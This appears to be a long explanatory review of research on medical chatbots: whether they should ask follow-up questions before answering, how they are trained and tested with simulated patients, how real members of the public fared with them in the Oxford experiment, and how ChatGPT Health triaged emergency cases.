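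OpenAI made both the model that abstained most and the two that abstained least. Building a large language model therefore doesn't inevitably produce one that answers immediately, and the developer's choices probably matter a great deal. Outsiders can't tell which choices made the difference, because the models may differ in their data, judges, rewards and much else. OpenAI says its published guidelines for model behaviour already state that it is better to admit uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. It has not published how much its training rewards a model for admitting uncertainty or asking.

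## Does it help to make models ask questions first?

In tests with simulated patients, models usually answer better when they ask questions first. Most of the benefit comes from asking at all, and choosing the questions cleverly adds less. The best-known exception is MEDIQ, the oldest of these experiments, in which several models did worse when given the option of asking.

### A consultation between two programs

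Li and colleagues built MEDIQ from about 1,270 MedQA exam questions and 140 dermatology cases. One program, the expert, receives a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second program, the patient, has the rest of the record and answers the expert's questions.

In the simplest version of the patient program, GPT-3.5 received the record with no further instructions, and it made things up. When asked about changes to its medication, it replied that it had started insulin the week before, although the record listed no medicines. The version that Li and colleagues chose splits the record into single facts, such as "Patient is not on any medications". It replies with at most two facts that answer the question, or says that it cannot answer. About 89% of its statements matched the record, compared with 56% for the simplest version.

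The expert works in five steps, which the researchers call modules:

1. *Initial assessment.* The model writes a paragraph about the symptoms, the answer options and the facts it still lacks. It does this only once.
2. *Abstention.* The model decides whether it is confident enough to answer. If it is, it skips to step 5.
3. *Question generation.* It writes one short question for the patient.
4. *Information integration.* The program adds the question and the reply to the conversation log and goes back to step 2.
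5. *Decision making.* The model picks an option.

The woman who can't sleep is the worked example in the paper's appendix. The sample outputs treat depression as the suspected cause from the start and include a question about when she usually goes to bed. The answer is that she goes to bed early but can't fall asleep, which she had more or less said already. The model's final choice is trazodone, one of the two antidepressants, which is reasonable, but the question contributed nothing to it. The question also didn't bring out the rest of her record, which mentioned the hopelessness, the weight loss and the wine, and stated that she had no thoughts of suicide.

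### Why the option to ask made some models worse

These models never asked questions without being invited to. When the prompt let them either ask or answer, they still answered most cases immediately, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered from the same facts with no option to ask. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the exam questions, for example, fell by 3.4 percentage points, or about 7%.

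| Model and test | First facts only, no questions | Option to ask | Best confidence check | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, exam questions | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-3.5, skin cases | 53.6% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, skin cases | 60.7% | 62.1% | 72.1% | 82.1% |

GPT-4 did better on both tests when it could ask questions, and Llama-3-70B did better on the skin cases. The average drop therefore came mostly from the weaker of these now outdated models.

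Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations to find out what had gone wrong. The model often asked for information that the record didn't contain, then asked for it again. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the dialogue as an ordinary paragraph, accuracy on the exam questions rose to about 48%, higher than when the model asked no questions. GPT-3.5 had obtained useful facts but had trouble using them when they were scattered through a conversation.

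The researchers then made the decision to ask or answer more explicit by having the model rate its confidence on a five-point scale. Each point was defined; "very confident", for example, required enough evidence to eliminate the other options. The model also explained each rating in a sentence, and the program averaged the ratings from three runs. The researchers report that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 22.3% over simply giving it the option to ask, but the figures in their table (42.2% to 50.2%) show a relative increase of 19%.

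Much of the improvement came from the written explanation, which the model could read when composing its next question. After reading in one explanation that the patient had listed his medicines but hadn't mentioned liver disease or allergies, the model asked about yellow skin and dark urine. Averaging three ratings without explanations made the results worse.

Li and colleagues calculate that even the best version closed only about half the gap between GPT-3.5's score with the first facts and its score with the full record. On the same exam questions, Llama-3-70B gained only 2.4 of a possible 26.2 points, or about 9%. A stronger model can do more with a full record, so missing facts can lower its score by more.

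The benefit also varied by specialty. Accuracy in ophthalmology rose from 18.2% to 45.5%, but this may have been a rise from two to five correct answers out of only eleven. In family medicine and psychiatry, which would cover the sleepless woman's case, the conversation sometimes confused the model.

MEDIQ also directly tests whether models fall back on general answers. The researchers had GPT-3.5 name the most common option for each question and checked how often its actual choice was the same. The two matched 50.0% of the time with no patient facts, 40.2% with the first facts, and 43.4% with the full record. The researchers describe this as a decreasing pattern, but the figure rose slightly with the full record, so the support for their explanation is modest.

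As models improve, MEDIQ becomes less informative about how well they ask questions. Huang and colleagues reported that the 30-billion-parameter model gets 60–70% of the cases right from the first facts alone. That is about as well as Llama-3-70B did when it could ask questions and used the best confidence check. A model can raise its MEDIQ score by knowing more medicine and guessing better among four options, without learning to ask useful questions. A better measure is whether the model obtained the facts that settle the case.

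### Choosing the most informative question

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, removed the answer options, so that the model had to name the disease itself. Their system is a program that runs around an ordinary language model. At each turn:

1. The model lists five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each.
2. It writes questions that would help to separate the leading diagnosis from each of the others, plus one question meant to turn up a disease that isn't on the list.
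3. For each question, it imagines that the patient says yes, then that the patient says no, and writes a new list of diagnoses for each reply.
4. The program asks the question with the highest score and uses the reply to update the probabilities.

It stops when the leading diagnosis passes 97%, when that diagnosis leads the next by more than 85 percentage points, or after ten questions.

Half the weight in the score goes to *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each diagnosis. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. MedClarify calculates the gain as

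gain = H(now) − ½ × [H(after yes) + H(after no)]

Suppose the woman who can't sleep is equally likely to have depression or simple insomnia, so H is 1. If a yes to "Do you feel hopeless?" would make depression 90% likely, lowering H to 0.47, and a no would make it 20% likely, lowering H to 0.72, the question's gain is 0.39 bits. A question about her bedtime that left both diagnoses at 50% would have no gain.

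The rest of the score is higher for questions whose two possible answers lead to very different diseases (35%) and for questions that keep a broad range of diseases under consideration (15%).

The headache example shows a weakness in the formula. Asking about sudden onset was the best policy there, but a yes raises the probability of a bleed from 2% to 15.5%, which makes the diagnosis *less* certain. MedClarify's formula also counts yes and no as equally likely, although only 11.6% of people would say yes. It therefore gives the question a gain of −0.18 bits, lower than the zero gain of an irrelevant question. With the true probabilities of yes and no, the gain is only 0.05 bits. The other parts of the score might still lead the system to ask the question. Even so, a system that only tries to reduce uncertainty gives no special priority to red flags, because entropy doesn't reflect how much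 more dangerous it is to miss a brain bleed than a migraine.

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases from three collections. They hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main symptom, and a simulated patient had the full record. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model. The last column is a simple average of the other three.

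| | NEJM Image Challenge | MEDIQ | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts hidden, no questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Facts hidden, ordinary follow-up questions | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| Facts hidden, MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
| Complete case, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 45.7% |

On average, MedClarify reduced the error rate from about 83% to 56%, a drop of roughly a third. The paper reports a reduction of about 48% in its introduction and 32.3% in its discussion, and the table supports the lower figure.

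Of the 27-point gain in accuracy, 21 points came from asking ordinary follow-up questions and about 6 from MedClarify's method of choosing questions. The method added even less with a newer model, GPT-5.1, raising its accuracy on the MEDIQ cases from 48.1% to 50.4%.

Ordinary questions did harm in the original MEDIQ study but probably helped in the MedClarify study because its plain questioner asked almost ten per case, whereas the earlier models usually answered at once. The MedClarify study also didn't offer four options to choose from, so a guess was much less likely to be right.

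MedClarify came within about two points of the accuracy on complete cases, but its simulated patient could report laboratory results and scans, the information that mattered most. Hiding only the laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 points and hiding only the scans lowered it by 16.6, compared with 7.2 for hiding the symptoms. In one sample conversation, the system asks a 67-year-old man with a painful rash for the result of his cold agglutinin test, a specialised blood test. A doctor with the chart open might be able to answer, but a man typing at home has probably never heard of the test.

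### When the comparison gets no extra facts

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* reports a much larger improvement, with much newer models. Its program takes its questions from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their symptoms, and rules out diagnoses that conflict with the patient's replies. It then passes the results to one of five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the answer. On 1,034 synthetic patients, the first diagnosis was exactly right in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.6% to 11.0% for the same models without the program.

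The comparison is lopsided because the models without the program never received the hidden facts. They either answered the incomplete question directly or rephrased it first. The experiment shows that the facts were valuable and that rewording a question can't replace them, but not that this program asks better questions than GPT-5.5 would if told to ask.

The scoring also exaggerates how badly the models did on their own. Without the program, they often missed the exact diagnosis but put the patient in the right broad category 75% to 84% of the time, compared with 89% to 91% with it. Three common respiratory infections made up 68% of the cases, and answering "viral sinusitis" for every patient would have been right 29% of the time, more often than any of the five models, including GPT-5.5, without extra facts.

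A second test asked whether a food was safe for someone with a particular health condition. This was a fairer comparison, because the prompts for the models without the program already included the condition. Of the 186 unsafe foods, Claude Opus 4.8 missed 6 with the program and 42 without it, and GPT-5.5 missed 14 instead of 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse, missing 26 instead of 5. It also became less likely to forbid safe foods, but missing an unsafe food is the error that can harm a patient with a condition such as kidney disease.

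### Rewarding the result of a question

A questioning program helps only people whose chatbot includes one, but training could change what the model does by default. The four training methods below differ mainly in what they reward.

Zhang and colleagues let the judge in preference training see what happens after a question. For each request, they simulate several users who want different answers. A direct answer's score is the number of users it suits, and a question's score is the number who get the right answer after replying to it. Asking the sleepless woman about hopelessness therefore scores higher than recommending treatment for insomnia. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages questions that make no difference.

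They tested the method on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, with three small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the models with F1, which measures how well the answers match the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 scored 31.5 before preference training. Training on ordinary preferences, from a judge that sees one reply, lowered this slightly to 30.9, and training on the new preferences raised it to 36.5. The other two models also scored more than 4 points higher with the new preferences than with the ordinary ones.

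Those models asked a question every time. The researchers also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering, but these learned less about *when* to ask. The Llama 2 version matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choice. It was better at identifying when its direct answer would be right (61.9% compared with 55.4%).

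One result suggests that the simulated users were too helpful. Asking first also improved answers to questions that had only one meaning. Llama 3 scored 31.2 on these when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. The researchers take this as a sign that questions help models recover correct answers in general. But the simulated user already knew the right answer, and although the researchers threw out replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have included strong hints.

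Li, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *ALFA*, used preference training to teach a model to ask better medical questions. They identified attributes of a good clinical question, such as clarity, focus and diagnostic relevance. They then had a model rewrite real follow-up questions from the r/AskDocs forum to be better or worse on one attribute at a time, and trained on the resulting pairs. On a test they built from the same forum, the trained model made 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors than standard instruction-tuned models, and its questions won 64.4% of head-to-head comparisons. The training rewards a well-phrased, relevant question even if the reply turns out not to matter.

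### Rewarding a whole consultation

The Chinese company Baichuan trained a medical model to take a full history (Dou, Yang and colleagues, *Baichuan-M3*, 2026). The model interviews a simulated patient, lists possible diagnoses, orders tests and makes a final diagnosis. A separate language model marks each stage against a checklist.

A checklist reward invites a model to ask about everything, several times over. The developers therefore also mark each exchange between the model and the patient. If an exchange repeats a question or creates a safety risk, they multiply the consultation's score by a penalty factor for that exchange alone. They compare the result with the average unpenalised score of other attempts at the same case:

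advantage = (penalty factor × consultation score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose the consultation scores 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1. An exchange with no faults has a factor of 1 and an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely. A repeated question has a factor of about 0.1 and an advantage of −6.2, so training strongly discourages it. An exchange with stiff wording has a factor of 0.9 and still gets a slightly positive advantage of +0.2. Training can therefore discourage a wasted question even when the consultation was good overall.

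Baichuan tested Baichuan-M3 on ScanBench, a set of 303 cases that the company made, each with about 29 facts to find. GPT-4.1 checked which of these facts the model had obtained. Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning, 12.4 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and more than 20 points ahead of hospital physicians with at least five years' experience. On the part covering red flags and urgent risks, the model scored 75.8 and the physicians scored 40.1.

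Baichuan set the exam after training its model on similar checklists, so its large lead is unsurprising. On HealthBench, which OpenAI designed, Baichuan-M3's lead over GPT-5.2 was only 1.8 points (65.1 to 63.3). Baichuan ran that comparison too, and other models have since overtaken both.

The physicians' score also needs careful interpretation. A doctor who settles a case with eight well-chosen questions would leave most of a 29-item checklist blank, and this might not affect the final diagnosis. The red-flag score is more worrying because those questions are quick and doctors are supposed to ask them, though a doctor who knows the patient is simulated may skip some.

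### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a small general-purpose model, with 3 billion parameters, to stop when it lacks a fact and say which fact is missing. Earlier rewards for abstention would give full marks to a model that told the sleepless woman only that it lacked information. *Abstain-R1* would give that reply 0.3 points, and would add the other 0.7 only if the model correctly named the missing fact.

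| | Question is answerable | Question is not answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong gap or none | −1 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right gap | −1 | +1 |

(The model also gets a point for following the required format on every kind of question.) For a model that would certainly solve the complete question, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the model is confident enough that something is missing. The threshold is again two-thirds if it can name the missing information, and about 87% if it can't. The reward therefore favours abstentions that name what is missing, which a patient could act on.

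After training, the model abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in the researchers' own test, up from 9.4%, and correctly identified what was missing in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52.2% and correctly identified what was missing in 46.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the models had identified the missing information correctly. On two tests by other researchers, which measured only abstention, the gains from training were about 10 and 9 points.

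The trained model also abstained on 20.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the 18.8% before training. When Liang and colleagues removed the −1 penalty, the model caught more of the unanswerable questions (82.4%) but abstained on 36.2% of the answerable ones. A health service would have to decide whether it is worse to answer an unanswerable question or to abstain on an answerable one, and the decision would differ between a rash and chest pain.

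A good prompt achieved much of the same improvement. With five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, the untrained model correctly identified what was missing in 44.4% of the unanswerable questions. It seems to have already had much of the ability but no indication that it should abstain. The test covers mathematics, general knowledge and some medical reasoning. The model never gets a reply, so it remains unknown how well Abstain-R1 would use the missing fact if a patient supplied it.

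### What the questions cost

Most of these tests apply little or no penalty for asking a question. MedClarify averaged nine questions per case, and the program with the knowledge graph asked roughly six questions per food. If a chatbot asked ten questions and 2% of the remaining people quit at each one, about 18% would have quit by the end. In the headache example, asking stopped being worthwhile once about 14% of people quit and stayed at home.

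A chatbot can avoid most of this loss by giving the urgent advice before it asks anything. For example, it could say, "If the headache reached full force within a minute, go to hospital now. If it didn't, tell me how it started." Someone who reads this and closes the window has still received the urgent advice. None of the studies above tested replies that combine a question with advice for the dangerous answer.

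Asking more questions can also make the final answer worse. When Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, accuracy eventually fell as the number grew. They suspect the later questions were often irrelevant or repeated.

In an emergency, the main harm from asking questions first is delay. One of the sample conversations in the MedClarify paper concerns a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. The ordinary questioner asks him ten questions and concludes that he has acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. MedClarify also asks ten, including one about alcohol, and correctly diagnoses pancreatitis. The paper presents this as a success for MedClarify, but both conditions need hospital treatment, and his first message was enough to show that he should go to hospital. The best reply was to tell him to call an ambulance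 and to leave any questions that would help the hospital until he had. A test that scores only the diagnosis doesn't measure this delay, and it gives the ordinary questioner no credit for a wrong diagnosis that would still have sent him to hospital.

Sometimes the patient doesn't know the answer, or gets it wrong. The program with the knowledge graph eliminates a diagnosis as soon as one reply conflicts with it, so a single mistake can permanently remove the right disease. If a patient answers each question correctly 95% of the time, about 23% of five-question conversations will include at least one wrong reply. The simulated patients in that study always answered correctly, with a plain yes or no. The study lists this as a limitation and suggests replacing elimination with probabilities, so that a later reply could bring a diagnosis back.

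The other simulated patients are nearly as cooperative. MEDIQ's patient recites facts from its chart. MedClarify's gives clear answers, one fact at a time, and Wong and colleagues warn that this may overstate how well the system would do with real people. Baichuan first tried patients who volunteered information and asked their own questions, but found they disrupted the consultations and made the results hard to reproduce. It then switched to passive patients and, in a quarter of the training conversations, had the patient interrupt with a scripted, usually anxious question.

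Real patients also have to interpret what a chatbot asks. If it asks whether a headache came on suddenly, a simulated patient with a brain bleed says yes because its record includes "sudden onset". A real patient may say no because the headache started yesterday, without realising that the question was about how quickly the pain reached its worst.

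## What happens when members of the public ask for advice?

In a large randomised experiment, people who used a chatbot to assess an illness were worse at naming it than people who looked it up in their usual way, and no better at deciding what to do about it. Yet the same chatbots nearly always named a relevant condition when given the whole case. Tests with simulated patients, the kind that show a benefit from asking questions, did little to predict how poorly real users would do.

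### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024 and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lungs and a bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history in more detail than the case needed, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

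The participants imagined having these symptoms at home. They chose one of five levels of care (self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance) and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the four doctors' combined list.

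Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. In three of them, a total of 997 people talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The other 301 people, in the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website, such as that of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each group supplied 600 responses.

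The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the same models mentioned when participants talked to them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care from the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
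| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, that ratio implies about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions the doctors had marked as red flags. The paper's abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which understates how badly they did at naming relevant conditions.

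Chatbot users chose the right care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The fall from 94.9% to 34.5% is the study's most quoted result, but the choice of care matters more for safety. Accuracy there fell by only about 12 points, from 56.3% to 44.2%. The models often recommended the wrong level of care even when they had every fact, so better descriptions from the participants could have fixed only part of the problem. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham suggested that this may be because models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and get far less practice at the open-ended decisions that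 doctors learn from experience.

The 94.9% may also overstate how well the models did. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and an answer needed only one match to count as correct, so a model that listed more conditions had more chances to be right.

### Where the information was lost

The table shows that models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they read the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points. Follow-up questions could reduce the first drop, but the second, larger drop happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

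To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message was incomplete. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine did not. For example, one person with the gallstones scenario complained of stomach pain without mentioning where it was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

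The models also misused facts they had. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

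Participants had trouble with the replies as well. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers explain that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. Some had narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

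Some users managed to correct a model. Llama 3 at first misread one participant's symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

The Star's claim that user error caused about half the mistakes is a doubtful reading of the 16 incomplete messages. Some participants filled the gaps later, and the count doesn't show which conversations ended in a mistake. Calling the gaps user error also means assuming that a patient should know what to mention. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, disagreed and told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

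Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether the NHS should teach people to use chatbots more safely. A short checklist (when and how fast the problem started, how bad it is, and what else has changed) might well improve a first message. But it couldn't cover every fact that matters in every illness, and it would help only people who had seen it.

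### The two headache messages

Two people played the same patient, a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Both described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and they got opposite advice.

One person told GPT-4o that their neck was too stiff to look down but did not say how the headache began, and GPT-4o advised them to rest. The other said the headache had started suddenly and also asked what to do, and GPT-4o replied that it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

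"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. The word "suddenly" conveys the fact a doctor would most want to know, so it was reasonable for the advice to change. But it was unreasonable to reassure the first person, because doctors look for difficulty bending the neck forward when they suspect meningitis or a bleed.

Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why the advice changed so much. The messages differed in several ways, including the direct request for advice at the end of the second. A model's output is also partly random, so the first message might have received a better reply on another try. Researchers would have to change one phrase at a time and send each version many times to find out which words mattered.

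### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers usually test medical knowledge with exam questions, so Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores could have predicted their results. They tested the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans, but their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario.

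An exam question leaves out the two steps where the conversations failed. Its writer has already chosen the relevant facts, and the test ends when the model answers, so nobody has to understand the answer or act on it. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji similarly writes that models do well with cases that clinicians have organised in their standard format, but may be unsafe with unstructured or incomplete information.

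The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap in scores because it is based on only ten scenarios. Some of these had few matching exam questions (six for tinnitus and ten for the brain bleed), so the exam scores for those topics could easily be far off.

Simulated patients should be a better test because they at least hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. GPT-4o started each conversation and made the final decisions, whereas the patient program in MEDIQ only answers questions.

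| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated participants chose the right level of care about as often as the models did on their own, so the conversation did no harm by that measure. Their choices also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

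Simulated users were little help in predicting which scenarios would give people trouble. On scenarios where simulated users of GPT-4o did 10 percentage points better at identifying the right level of care, real users did only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the results of simulated and real users showed no visible relationship, though with ten scenarios per model the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

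These results don't show that follow-up questions fail with real people. The experiments that found a benefit compared different ways of questioning the same simulated patient, and the one that worked better may also work better with real people. But the improvement could be much smaller, because a person can misunderstand the question, not answer it, or ignore the advice that follows.

### Old models and made-up symptoms

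All three models are now out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the model in the study, and that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That ratio means little without knowing how often the old model asked one. A rate of 5% of conversations would put the new models at 30%, while 15% would put them at 90%.

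Newer models would probably also choose the right level of care more often when they have all the facts. It's less clear that they would prevent the second loss, in which people overlooked or rejected correct suggestions. A reply that clearly recommends one action might help more than a list of possible conditions.

The participants were also acting, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone earning £2.25 for the task may try less hard than someone in pain, and can't answer questions the scenario doesn't cover. But participants had the important facts in writing, including the sudden onset, whereas a real patient may be frightened or may not have noticed them. The control group was acting too, so acting alone is unlikely to explain why chatbot users were worse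 at naming conditions.

That control group was also a demanding comparison, because many of its members used the NHS website, which is free and reliable. A chatbot might do more for people without such a source. Bean and colleagues note that AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when they collected their data. The comparison would be harder to repeat today, because a control group that uses a search engine may be reading a language model's answer.

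A Chinese trial enrolled nearly five times as many people as the Oxford experiment, which Flashman's November 2026 article still describes as the largest user study yet. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. Having both answers makes it possible to measure how much each person improved, which the Oxford design did not allow. The trial ran from April to July 2025, and the registry entry contains no results.

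The study's exclusion rules may make DeepSeek look better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek, or in under three minutes with the search engine. Many people who send one message and accept the reply, as real users often do, would probably finish quickly.

The Oxford team also plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*.

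### Do people like it when a chatbot asks?

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to a chatbot that asks them about their health problems. They ran three rounds of interviews with 33 Americans, then a randomised comparison with 130 more. They used a modified version of Google's Gemini model, called Wayfinding AI, and improved it after each round.

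In the first round, ten people tried one version that answered immediately and another that asked at least four questions first. Eight preferred to wait for the answer. One said it was more like talking to a doctor.

In the second round, the chatbot scattered follow-up questions through long answers, and only one person in ten directly answered one. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't realise that the chatbot wanted a reply. A man who had asked about tinnitus said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself."

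The researchers therefore tried moving the answer to a side panel, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column. The final version used the side panel and updated the answer as the user supplied more facts. Users who ignored the questions still received an answer, though it might be general.

In the randomised comparison, each participant discussed the same health question with Wayfinding AI and with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, for at least three minutes per system. Most participants shared their conversations.

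| | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| First reply asked a specific clarifying question | 87.7% | 8.0% |
| First reply asked nothing | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Average turns, questions about the cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Average turns, other questions | 3.43 | 4.44 |

The Gemini column is a rare measurement of how often an ordinary model asks members of the public for missing facts, though some questions, such as those about vaccines or diets, may have been answerable without more information. Conversations about symptoms were longer with Wayfinding AI, and people more often gave the details it asked for. The difference in length for other questions could be due to chance.

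Participants were more satisfied with Wayfinding AI on five of six measures, including how helpful it was and how well it suited their situation. In a direct comparison of the two chatbots, they also preferred Wayfinding AI on helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, tailoring and understanding of their goals, but they had no clear preference about which to use in future. People may like being asked about themselves but still want a quick answer next time.

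The study can't show how many people would give up when a chatbot asks questions, because participants had agreed to spend three minutes with each one. Google was also testing its own product. The two chatbots looked different, so the side panel may account for some of the preference.

Sayres and colleagues measured participants' impressions rather than their health decisions. They told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them, and the ratings don't show whether anyone learned the right cause of a symptom or would have sought the right care. The Oxford experiment is one reason to be careful with such ratings. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

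### What people actually do

Much of the research on chatbots has the same gap. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice rely largely on what they say they intend to do.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that followed both people's intentions and the care they received after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. The platform reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. This is encouraging for AI advice in general, but a platform built to assess symptoms may question people quite differently from a general chatbot.

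A Google chatbot has also taken medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules they had set in advance. With only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. The physicians also corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, a safeguard that people who use a chatbot at home don't have.

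## Do health chatbots miss emergencies, or do the tests mislead?

In the best-known independent test of a health chatbot, ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two in about half of its answers to emergency cases. The count is correct, but it covers only two medical conditions and comes from a prompt that required a one-letter answer. When other researchers gave the same cases to six other models, the share of answers that recommended less urgent care than needed ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on how the researchers worded the case and whether the model had to pick a letter.

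### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They collected 960 responses by presenting each of the 60 vignettes in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms.

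Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted two neighbouring levels. The headline figures come from the other half, where they accepted only one.

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
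| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

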